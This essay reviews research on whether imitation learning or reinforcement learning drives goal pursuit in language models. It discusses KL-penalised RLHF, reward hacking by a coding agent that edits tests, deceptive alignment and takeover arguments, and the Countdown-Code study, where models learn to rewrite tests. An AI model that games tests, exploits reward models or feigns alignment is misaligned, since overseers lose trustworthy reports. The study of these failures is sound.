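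*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) used a graded reward, based on how much a written thought raised the log-probability of the recorded token compared with a copy of the model that predicted without thinking. A thought that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.2 gets a reward of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. This training raised the average score of a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights on maths and science benchmarks from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary pretraining on the same tokens raised it to 30.9.

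The copy lags behind the model by design, partly to limit reward hacking. In the algorithm as published, however, the copy's score is the same for every thought at a given position, so it cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. The protection comes instead from having the model write each thought before it has access to the token, so a thought scores well on average only if it improves the prediction.

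Both methods are RL by the textbook definition. They give the model more freedom than ordinary pretraining because its reasoning doesn't have to match any recorded text. But the corpus stays fixed, and the reward still depends on agreement with existing text. Dong and colleagues argue that exact matching minimizes the risk of reward hacking, which is plausible when the checker only compares bytes.

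Li and colleagues, at Tencent, gave up some of that protection. Their model predicts the whole next sentence, and a second language model judges whether the prediction means the same as the original. They found comparison with a single sentence too strict, so they told the judge to accept predictions that matched the beginning of a longer passage. The method raised a 4-billion-weight Qwen model from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. But the model can also be rewarded because the judge made a mistake, for example by accepting a sentence too vague to be a real prediction.

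Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested whether RL has to wait until pretraining is finished. They pretrained a model with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to copies saved along the way, rewarding correct maths answers. On the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, RL raised accuracy on grade-school problems from about 2% to about 18%, although some runs at that stage failed to improve. Averaging the imitation and RL gradients at every step gave a better chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts than the usual SFT followed by RL. Contrary to the view that imitation is gentle and RL disruptive, SFT lowered scores on six benchmarks outside maths by 4 to 8 points on average, while RL left them nearly unchanged.

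Pointing out that pretraining also optimizes answers the view that imitators are mild because nothing has optimized them, but it doesn't address Byrnes's claim that pretraining doesn't select outputs for their results. The derivation is consistent with that claim, because a model gets the reward only by predicting the recorded token.

The conversions do show that the labels "imitation" and "reinforcement learning" don't reliably indicate whether training selects for results. Dong and colleagues used RL without rewarding any effect on the world. The coding agent was retrained only to imitate its own successes, and it came to edit tests half the time. When developers add model-generated text to a pretraining corpus because it passed a test, a base model can pick up habits that earned rewards for another model, including any exploits the test missed.

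## Is RLHF reinforcement learning or a form of conditioning?

RLHF is RL by the textbook definition, but it usually penalizes the model for moving away from the prior, the distribution it started with, and this penalty changes which policy is best. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that training with the penalty is a kind of conditioning, because it updates the prior on evidence much as Bayes' rule updates a belief. On that view, RLHF has more in common with filtering a model's outputs than with the program that paused Tetris to avoid losing.

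### The penalized objective and its optimum

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for each nat of divergence from the prior $\pi_0$. At $\beta=1$, moving one nat away from the prior improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 1.

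Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of what the best policy is. Define a candidate

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y)=\beta\ln Z+\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$. Putting this into the objective cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

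$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using calculus.

The formula multiplies each response's prior probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because the constant cancels in the rescaling. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means little unless we also know the scale of the rewards.

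### One formula from imitation to maximization

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on an essay, and the model has three possible responses. One is honest, one is flattering, and one exploits a quirk of the reward model, for example by padding the reply with confident-sounding headings. Their prior probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 1, 1.5 and 3.

| Policy | Honest | Flattering | Exploitative | Average reward | Divergence (nats) |
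|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.35 | 0 |
| Optimum at $\beta=10$ | 57.8% | 30.4% | 11.8% | 1.39 | 0.002 |
| Optimum at $\beta=1$ | 32.7% | 27.0% | 40.3% | 1.94 | 0.33 |
| Optimum at $\beta=0.25$ | 0.2% | 0.7% | 99.1% | 2.98 | 2.23 |

At $\beta=10$ the best policy is nearly a copy of the prior, and at $\beta=0.25$ it almost always exploits the reward model. The exploit becomes more likely than the honest response when $\beta$ falls below about 1.12. The best policies at all three values come from the same algorithm, reward model and prior, so a forecaster who knows only that a developer used RLHF can't tell which of these policies to expect.

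Without a penalty, the objective is the average reward, which is highest when the top-scoring response gets all the probability. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite cases in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation where maximizing reward made a model's text less fluent and more repetitive. They stress that collapse is a different problem from a faulty reward, since even a perfect reward would leave the model with a single output, or a few tied ones.

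Collapse onto a single output is not obviously bad if that output really is the best one. Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation people may want only the best answer, though they point out that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is. The harm is more obvious when the reward is faulty, as in the example, where the surviving response is the one that exploits the reward.

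Collapse isn't inherent to RL either. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing average reward, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. Training then settles on producing outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the example, that gives 18% honest, 27% flattering and 55% exploitative outcomes, with no KL penalty. The same division turns a reward for matching recorded text into ordinary pretraining.

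### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gives to the evidence, then rescales. Korbak and colleagues point out that the optimum of RLHF has this form. The pretrained model supplies the prior. The evidence is that the response is optimal according to the reward, and a response $y$ has probability $e^{r(y)}$ of being optimal, for rewards of zero or less.

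To apply this to the essay, subtract 3 from every reward, which doesn't affect the optimum. The rewards become −2, −1.5 and 0, and the evidence has a probability of 13.5% given the honest response, 22.3% given the flattering one and 100% given the exploit. Bayes' rule then gives the exploit a probability of

$$\frac{0.1\times 1}{0.6\times 0.135+0.3\times 0.223+0.1\times 1}\approx 0.40,$$

which is the figure for $\beta=1$. Setting $\beta$ to 0.25 raises each evidence probability to the fourth power, as if the same evidence had arrived four times independently. Near-maximization is therefore also conditioning, on evidence that the model treats as overwhelming.

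Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They reason that maximizing reward without the penalty degrades the model, while other methods that minimize a divergence from a target distribution work well without being RL. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimizes such a divergence, not because it maximizes reward. This explains well why a model stays fluent after RLHF. It is less relevant to loopholes, because the target distribution incorporates the reward and its flaws. They acknowledge that a reward model is only a proxy and that language models can exploit its errors.

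Conditioning does not guarantee mild behaviour either. Dymetman shows that with a pass-or-fail reward, the optimum approaches the prior conditioned on passing as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. He calls this the filtered model, since sampling from the prior and discarding failures gives the same distribution. For the coding agent, one round of this filtering raises edits from 1% of runs to only 1.7%. But if the bug is so hard that repairs pass one time in a thousand, the filtered model edits the test 91% of the time. Conditioning can multiply a behaviour's probability by at most 1 divided by the pass rate, which is a tight limit on easy tasks and a very loose one on hard tasks.

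### RLHF as imitation

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, approach the question from the other side. They derive RLHF as imitation of the responses that people chose. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Start from a policy of the form $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)}/Z$, with an adjustable reward $r$.
2. Fit it to the chosen responses by behaviour cloning. The loss for a chosen response $y_w$ is $-r(y_w)+\ln\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)}$, plus a constant.
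3. The sum runs over every possible response, so replace it with two samples, the chosen response and the rejected one $y_l$, weighted equally. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes $\ln\big(1+e^{-(r(y_w)-r(y_l))}\big)$, the standard loss for training a reward model.
4. Train a network to match the fitted policy by minimizing the divergence from the network to it. This is the RL stage of RLHF with $\beta=1$.

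The third step, the two-sample approximation, removes the term that would have penalized high rewards for unseen exploits. The full loss penalizes the reward model for overrating any response the prior might produce. In the essay example, raising the exploit's reward from 0 to 3 would add 0.48 nats to the loss for every other chosen response. In the two-sample version, an exploit that never appeared in a comparison adds nothing to the loss, however high its reward.

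The example also shows how much the two methods can differ when the reward model is right about what people choose. The standard loss assumes that people prefer response $a$ to $b$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))})$. With rewards of 1.5 for flattery and 1 for honesty, they choose flattery 62% of the time. If developers draw pairs from the prior and people choose at these rates, the chosen responses are 51% honest, 33% flattering and 16% exploitative. A perfect imitator of the chosen responses would match those percentages. RLHF at $\beta=1$ would exploit the quirk 40% of the time, because it multiplies the prior by $e^r$, which favors high-reward responses more than picking the winner of one comparison does.

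Xiao and colleagues accept that SFT on chosen responses and RLHF behave differently in practice, but say the two would have the same optimum given complete data and unlimited computation. They attribute the difference to the direction of the divergence, which makes SFT cover everything in the data and RLHF concentrate on the responses with the highest rewards. But with the numbers above, the two optima differ even with complete data, unless the reward comes from the full loss in the second step.

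Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, is supervised learning on a fixed dataset, yet in theory it has the same optimum as RLHF. Its derivation rearranges the formula for that optimum to give the reward, $\beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ plus a constant, and substitutes this into the preference probability. Developers can compute the resulting loss from recorded pairs, without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) places SFT and DPO in a single mathematical framework.

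### Why cloning successes is RL

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show why fine-tuning a model on its own successful responses, as STaR does, is a form of RL.

Let $P$ be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly, which is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y)$ over all correct responses. Since the gradient of $\pi_\theta(y)$ is $\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y)$,

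$$\nabla\ln P=\frac{\nabla P}{P}=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{P}\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y).$$

The fraction $\pi_\theta(y)/P$ is how often $y$ appears among the model's correct responses, so the right-hand side is the average SFT update on those responses. The left-hand side is the direction that most increases the log-probability of success. Training the model to imitate its own correct responses therefore increases the reward, even if the developer never writes down an RL objective.

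REINFORCE follows $\nabla P$ and cloning follows $\nabla\ln P$, so for a single prompt they point in the same direction. They differ in how heavily they weight hard prompts. If the model solves a prompt 1% of the time, cloning multiplies $\nabla P$ by 100. GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm that compares responses to the same prompt and divides by the spread of their rewards, multiplies it by about 10. At a success rate of 50%, both multiply it by 2. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer either weighting to plain REINFORCE. For a sufficiently flexible model, all three methods have the same optimum, which puts all the probability on responses the checker counts as correct, including those that pass by editing the test.

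They also point out that none of these methods can clone or reinforce a response the model never produces, whether that response is correct or an exploit.

This argument assumes that the developer draws fresh samples after every update. Often the dataset is fixed, and the samples come from an older model or a different one. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that SFT on filtered data still maximizes a lower bound on an RL objective. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, spell out the proof. Suppose the data come from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that succeeds with probability $c$. The expected reward of the new policy equals the average, over samples from the reference, of the reward times the ratio $u=\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. For any positive number, $u\ge 1+\ln u$. Failures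 have a reward of zero and drop out, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)]\;\ge\;c\left(1+\mathbb{E}_{\text{successes}}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]\right).$$

Training can change only the $\ln\pi_\theta(y)$ on the right, averaged over successful samples, and that is the SFT objective.

The bound becomes looser as the model moves away from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time and training makes all its successes more likely by the same factor. The bound then guarantees a success rate of 17% when the true rate is 20%, but only 32% when the true rate is 90%. Filtered SFT is therefore close to RL near the reference policy and only loosely related to it further away.

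Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving more weight to successful examples that the new model has come to favour, which makes SFT behave more like RL. Fresh samples also help. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that a model trained only on successes tends to stay near the policy that generated them, which limits progress until the developer samples again.

Repeated filtering has the same effect as lowering $\beta$. After nine rounds of retraining on passing runs, the coding agent's edits appeared in half of all runs. Using the logarithm of each strategy's pass rate as the reward, with $\beta=1/9$, gives exactly the same policy.

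### When training misses the optimum

All these equivalences hold at ideal optima, which a real model may be unable to reach. The filtered model for the coding agent edits the test in 1.7% of runs and passes every time. To imitate it, the agent would have to produce only the repairs that work. If the agent can't tell which repairs work and can control only how often it edits the test, penalized RL multiplies the odds of an edit by $e^{0.4/\beta}$, since edits pass 40 percentage points more often than repairs. The agent then edits the test in 36% of runs at $\beta=0.1$ and in 97% at $\beta=0.05$. An agent that could pick out the working repairs would stay at 1.7% at either value.

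Dymetman calls this kind of mismatch misspecification and demonstrates it with a model small enough to solve exactly. The model generates three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence passes if its first and last tokens are the same. The model has no access to the first token when it generates the last, so it can't represent the filtered model. With a reward of 1 for a pass and $\beta=0.2$, training puts 97% of the probability on three of the nine passing sequences, those that repeat one token throughout. The filtered model would give about half the probability to the other six. At $\beta=0.1$, training puts 97% on a single sequence.

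Even a version that can represent the filtered model collapses when training starts from the prior with a very small $\beta$. Starting from a solution for a moderate $\beta$ largely avoids this. The toy example is tiny, and Dymetman presents collapse in larger models as a qualitative prediction. Still, collapse is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to treat a low-$\beta$ RL run as simple conditioning.

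### Training without the penalty

The Bayesian reading also requires a penalty, and much recent RLVR has none. *DAPO* (2025), an open RL recipe for reasoning models, removes it, arguing that such models have to move far from their starting point anyway. *Gazal-R1* (2025), on a medical reasoning model, sets it to zero and adds that keeping a copy of the reference model takes too much computation. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the penalty exists to keep a model where its learned reward is reliable, so it may be unnecessary when a program can check the answers. This argument is more convincing for maths answers than for code, where models can pass tests without solving the task.

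Other developers have kept the KL penalty. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) includes it in its standard GRPO objective. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), on image generation and editing, uses coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02. *APO* (2025) found that, on visual reasoning, a model trained without the penalty learned faster at first, then got worse and lost general abilities. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty and that a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this.

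That last number is hard to reconcile with the formula for the optimum. At $\beta=0.0001$, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{10{,}000}$, which is effectively maximization. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which changes the exact factor but not its general size. If so small a penalty stabilizes training, it must do so by changing how the policy develops during training, because it barely changes the optimum.

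Removing the penalty doesn't necessarily send a model far from its prior, either. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, using GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They compared this with SFT on the same prompts. At similar accuracy on the new task, RL moved the model less and left its scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially. They attribute this to RL reinforcing only what the model already produces, whereas SFT pulls it towards whatever the dataset contains. In a simplified setting, they prove that RL without a penalty converges to the successful policy closest to the prior, which is Dymetman's filtered model. Dymetman's toy example suggests where this might stop holding. As $\beta$ falls, the policy there first approaches the filtered model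 and then moves sharply away.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting, not loophole-seeking, but they also tested whether the algorithm itself made the difference. On a small digit-recognition task, they found the perfectly accurate labelling closest to the original model and used SFT to train on it. That model forgot less than the one trained with RL. When they used SFT to copy the outputs of an RL-trained model, the copy showed the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as RL. The distribution a model learned, rather than the choice between imitation and RL, predicted how much it forgot.

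## Can copying behaviour produce goal pursuit?

Most recordings of people at work show them trying to achieve something, such as fixing a bug or winning a chess game. A model that copies them well will look as if it wants the same things, but forecasters need to know how it will pursue them. It might act out a goal only in the kinds of situation it met in training. It might also pursue the goal in new situations, where the recorded actions no longer work. Or it might pursue the goal harder than its demonstrators did, at the expense of things they would have protected. There is good evidence that models trained by imitation can act out goals, mixed evidence that they pursue them in new situations, and little evidence that imitation alone makes them pursue goals harder than the people they copy.

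### Asking an imitator for a high score

Labelling recordings with their results is one way to get goal-directed behaviour from imitation. Chen, Lu and colleagues did this in 2021 with the decision transformer. They trained a model on recorded runs to predict each action from the situation and the return, meaning the total reward still to come. When a user asks for a high return, the model produces the actions that went with high returns in the data.

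Suppose we take the programmers who edited the test once in 100 attempts, label each of their runs as a pass or a failure, and train a model to predict the action from the label. If we then ask for a pass, an ideal imitator will edit the test 1.7% of the time on the easier bug and 91% of the time on the very hard one. The filtered model has the same rates, because discarding failures and asking for a pass both condition on success. Training uses only the ordinary imitation loss.

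An imitator of this kind can reliably produce only results that somebody recorded. If we ask for a higher return than any recorded run achieved, the model is outside its training data, and the training loss no longer determines what it does.

### Chess without search

Chess programs traditionally choose moves by searching through possible continuations and comparing the results. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of this a network could learn by supervised training alone. They had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in the positions from 10 million online games, which gave 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. To play, a program picks the move with the highest predicted chance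 of winning.

The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers. Its rating against other programs was much lower, at 2299, compared with 2713 for the Stockfish version it learned from. Ruoss and colleagues call its play against humans grandmaster level, but *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the label because nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls.

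The network copied Stockfish's judgements of every move, not just its choices. In a comparison of smaller networks, one trained only to copy Stockfish's best moves (behaviour cloning) solved 65.7% of puzzles, while one trained to predict the value of every move solved 83.3%. Ruoss and colleagues found that most of the difference came from the second network having more training examples.

The full-size network has a weakness in positions it has almost won. Several moves may all get the top estimate, and because the network has no record of its earlier moves, it can switch between winning plans without completing any of them. It plays toward a win one move at a time, which usually works, but this switching sometimes leads to a draw or even a loss. Ruoss and colleagues therefore had Stockfish choose among the top moves in these positions.

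Chess also shows that both labels can fit the same system. Ruoss and colleagues list another engine, Leela Chess Zero, as trained by RL, while Miłosz and colleagues describe a Leela network as an imitator. Both descriptions are fair because Leela's training games come from self-play with search, and its policy network learns to copy how often the search visited each move.

### New positions and new rules

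Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size to copy Stockfish's best moves. They first removed from the training data positions that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as those with three white queens. The clone fully solved 54.7% of puzzles of the excluded kind, compared with 58.8% of familiar ones.

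The clone did worse against Stockfish when the starting position changed. In Chess960 the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, and the aim is still checkmate. In tournaments against weakened versions of Stockfish, the clone finished above levels 0, 1 and 2 in ordinary chess but above only level 0 in Chess960. Stockfish loses little from the shuffle because it searches the same way from any position, while the clone relies partly on familiar patterns. Against opponents on Lichess, many of them human, the clone's ratings in the two games were almost the same. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar openings, so the shuffle hurts both sides.

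The hardest test was Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The clone came last. It won 31 of its 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black, according to the paper's table of results (the text gives 76 for Black, which matches the total for both colours). Capturing pieces usually helps in ordinary chess too, so the clone could win some games as Black without adjusting to the new aim. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because it searches for a checkmate that doesn't exist.

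Mészáros and colleagues also built positions with up to 15 white knights. The clone still made legal moves 90.2% of the time but chose Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time. So in chess, a clone's ability to follow the rules carries over to unfamiliar positions much better than its pursuit of the goal. This is mildly reassuring about imitators, but language models are trained on trillions of tokens, which cover far more varied situations than chess positions do.

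### Playing better than the demonstrators

An imitator can be more skilled than anyone it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on the moves of chess games between people rated no higher than a chosen limit. The models trained with limits of 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of around 1500.

They did so only at a low sampling temperature. Temperature adjusts a model's probabilities before a program samples from them, usually by raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescaling. Low temperatures therefore concentrate the probability on the most likely option. Zhang and colleagues prove that at a temperature of 1 an ideal imitator can't beat its best demonstrator if all demonstrators are equally likely to supply the move in any position. The imitator's choices are then an average of the demonstrators'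 choices, and its average reward is an average of their rewards.

Suppose five players each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise blunder, each in a different way. At a temperature of 1, the imitator also finds the best move 40% of the time. Near zero, it always plays the best move, because each blunder makes up only 12% of the players' moves. But if all five favour the same blunder, a low temperature makes the imitator blunder every time. This may be why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The games in its data were less varied, so there were fewer individual mistakes to average out.

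*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect with invented facts. Its 100 simulated experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A language model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. The paper describes two other ways to surpass the sources. A model can learn each subject mainly from the experts who know it, or combine facts that no single expert knows together. For example, if one expert knows where a person was born and another knows who governs that town, the model may be able to name the governor of the person's birthplace.

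None of this gives the imitator stronger goals than its sources had. Lowering the temperature makes it more likely to do whatever most demonstrators do. In the programmer example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the odds of repairing the program from 99:1 to 9,801:1, which makes the test safer. On a task where most demonstrators cheat, the same setting would make the imitator cheat nearly every time. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts can't.

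Even RL aimed directly at winning added only a little to a strong chess clone. Miłosz and colleagues trained the clone, a Leela network, by self-play without search for about two thousand steps. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed level or improved slightly. The newly solved puzzles were ones the clone had nearly solved before, and none had a solution to which it had given less than about a 5% chance. When they trained a copy on puzzles alone, it solved more puzzles but lost roughly 260 rating points in games.

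### The argument from indistinguishability

Michael Cohen, at the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter, at Google DeepMind, give the most careful defence of imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and argue that very few of the people who might gain it would then accept human extinction. An advanced imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating humans very badly, and the failure would be easy to detect. Since training pushes the model towards being indistinguishable from its demonstrators, anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain in detail how the training goes wrong.

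Cohen and Hutter restate six such explanations in their own words and reply to them. Three of the explanations are about how an imitator might come to pursue goals.

Cohen and Hutter attribute one argument that imitation can produce goal pursuit to the AI researcher David Krueger. "Accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler description than "accomplish X as a human would". A learner biased toward simple explanations might therefore model some human actions as optimal for X, and then do what is really optimal, which could include seizing resources. Cohen and Hutter answer that no human action in the data resembles taking over the world as a precaution. A predictor also has to explain all of its data, and assuming that people act like people in most contexts but like perfect optimizers in a few would complicate the explanation.

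Some invented numbers show why the second part of this reply is strong. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe how humans choose and 100 bits to describe optimal choice. A model of a small dataset of skilled actions might use the optimal description because it is shorter. But a model of the whole corpus needs the 1,000-bit description anyway. Applying that description to one more context adds no bits, while making an exception adds at least 100. The human explanation is therefore simpler, even in contexts with few examples.

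The reply is weaker if the demonstrators are RL-trained models, since "do whatever passes the test" may be a short and accurate description of some of their behaviour. The fictional-facts experiment also supports part of Krueger's premise. Abreu and colleagues attribute their model's ability to combine facts to a preference for simple structure over memorizing what each expert wrote. That preference led the model to true answers beyond those in its sources, but not to a new aim.

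Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a model able to simulate human means-end reasoning must contain the ability to do such reasoning. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, the subroutine that does this reasoning would then find that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends. They object that predicting people requires only the kind of planning people do, which is decent and a bit lazy. They add that a planning subroutine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of their effects. It outputs a plan, such as which emails a manufacturer would send, and something else has to carry the plan out.

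The chess network Leela gives some evidence on this, because researchers can inspect it in detail. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in its policy network, which represents future moves in a way that affects the move it chooses. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then read off the move each layer would have played. In 8,648 puzzles, some intermediate layer had the winning move but the final layer replaced it, usually with a quieter one. The look-ahead was still working in these cases. When they steered the network away from its learned preference for safe play, it recovered 71.7% of the solutions.

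So Yudkowsky is right that training a network to copy can build planning into it. But the planning does not necessarily control what the network does, because learned habits can override it. Sandmann and colleagues found that cautious habits overrode the planning in chess, the only domain they studied.

The point about carrying out plans is weaker for AI agents. Developers connect a coding agent's output to a terminal, so a plan the agent writes can become commands a moment later. People are then protected by the agent planning as its demonstrators would, so their safety again depends on who the demonstrators were.

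The last of the three is deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. In the version that Cohen and Hutter apply to imitation, training produces a network that contains an agent with its own goal. The agent works out that it is being trained, imitates people well so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursues its goal once developers deploy the model. Hubinger and colleagues wrote only that this might happen, and their examples were about RL.

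Cohen and Hutter argue that such an agent would need to believe that the world continues after the next update and that its outputs change that world. In their view it has no reason to form these beliefs, because imitation training selects for whatever improves the current prediction. The argument is less convincing for a language model, whose training text may well describe how developers train and deploy such models. Still, the availability of these facts doesn't make them useful for predicting the next token.

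Cohen and Hutter's other reply is that training should gradually turn the hidden agent's weights to something more useful. To imitate well, the network must contain a part that computes what a human would do. During training, the agent only has to approve that part's answer, which takes no intelligence. Each update changes the agent's weights along with the rest, and the agent can't steer the update because approving is its only safe choice. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and that it gets more complicated if the agent and the imitator share weights. It also leaves open how long the process takes, and it applies only while the training is imitation. RLVR can reward a part of the network that plans for results, and most leading models now go through RLVR.

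On the whole these replies are good, and they make it unlikely that a pure imitator of humans would try to take over. But they support only a narrow claim about human extinction and human demonstrators. People cheat on tests, and a perfect imitator would cheat as often as they do. The argument also doesn't cover imitators of other models. Cohen and Hutter suggest that regulators may safely treat imitation learners differently from agents that plan over the long term. A regulator who did so would have to decide how to classify a model trained only to imitate the outputs of an RL-trained model.

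### A few cheats among thousands of demonstrations

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a teacher model occasionally cheats. The tasks come from the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives two files, one with the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and the other with the test. It may rewrite both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. A response that earns the proxy reward without the true one counts as a hack.

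They first trained eight open models from the Llama and Qwen families with RLVR alone, using GRPO. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles, although the loophole was available throughout.

Next they added an imitation stage. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as a developer without access to the true reward might do. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a real solution, and about 1.2% of the solutions they kept were hacks. They fine-tuned the models on this data and then ran RLVR.

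The models began RLVR with hacking rates near zero. Within 100 steps, some that had resisted the loophole were exploiting it. Hacking rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most likely token, and 85.0% with ordinary sampling. Both models also solved fewer puzzles without the loophole as they learned to exploit it. Two smaller models that had resisted, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked.

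RL was still necessary. The fine-tuned models cheated at about the same 1.2% rate as the examples in their data, as faithful imitation should produce, and RL then raised the rate to 96%. A model that copies the 1.2% rate will produce at least one hack in eight attempts at a puzzle about 9% of the time. A hack that disables the test always passes, so RL reinforces it whenever other attempts fail. Going from 1.2% to 96% takes only 6.3 bits, less than the 8.2 that post-training supplies in Byrnes's invented proof.

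The best evidence that the cheating demonstrations mattered comes from a run without them. Khalifa and colleagues deleted every hack from the fine-tuning data, fewer than 200 of 15,599 demonstrations, and otherwise trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as before, with the same stages, RL algorithm and reward. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model ended up solving about 78% of puzzles honestly, more than under any other countermeasure they tried.

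To test whether the proportion of hacks matters, they also fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 solutions, replacing honest ones with hacks so that 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. They then used the same amount of RL on each.

| Model | Final hacking rate, 5% hacks | Final hacking rate, 10% and 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | 45–52% |

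The 5% version was always the slowest to start hacking. Since the number of examples stayed the same, the difference comes from the proportion of hacks. Honest demonstrations may also keep a model from cheating. Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 60% of the time after RLVR alone, but only about 19% after imitating data that was 95% honest. This comparison is only a hint, because the two experiments differ in other ways.

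The demonstrations also appear to have determined how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after imitation and RL, nearly always rewrote the test so that it accepted anything, much as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B, after RL alone, left the test intact and changed the puzzle. For example, when the target was 57, it reached 175 and changed the target to match. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches a particular exploit as well as a tendency to cheat. The two models differ in size, which weakens the comparison.

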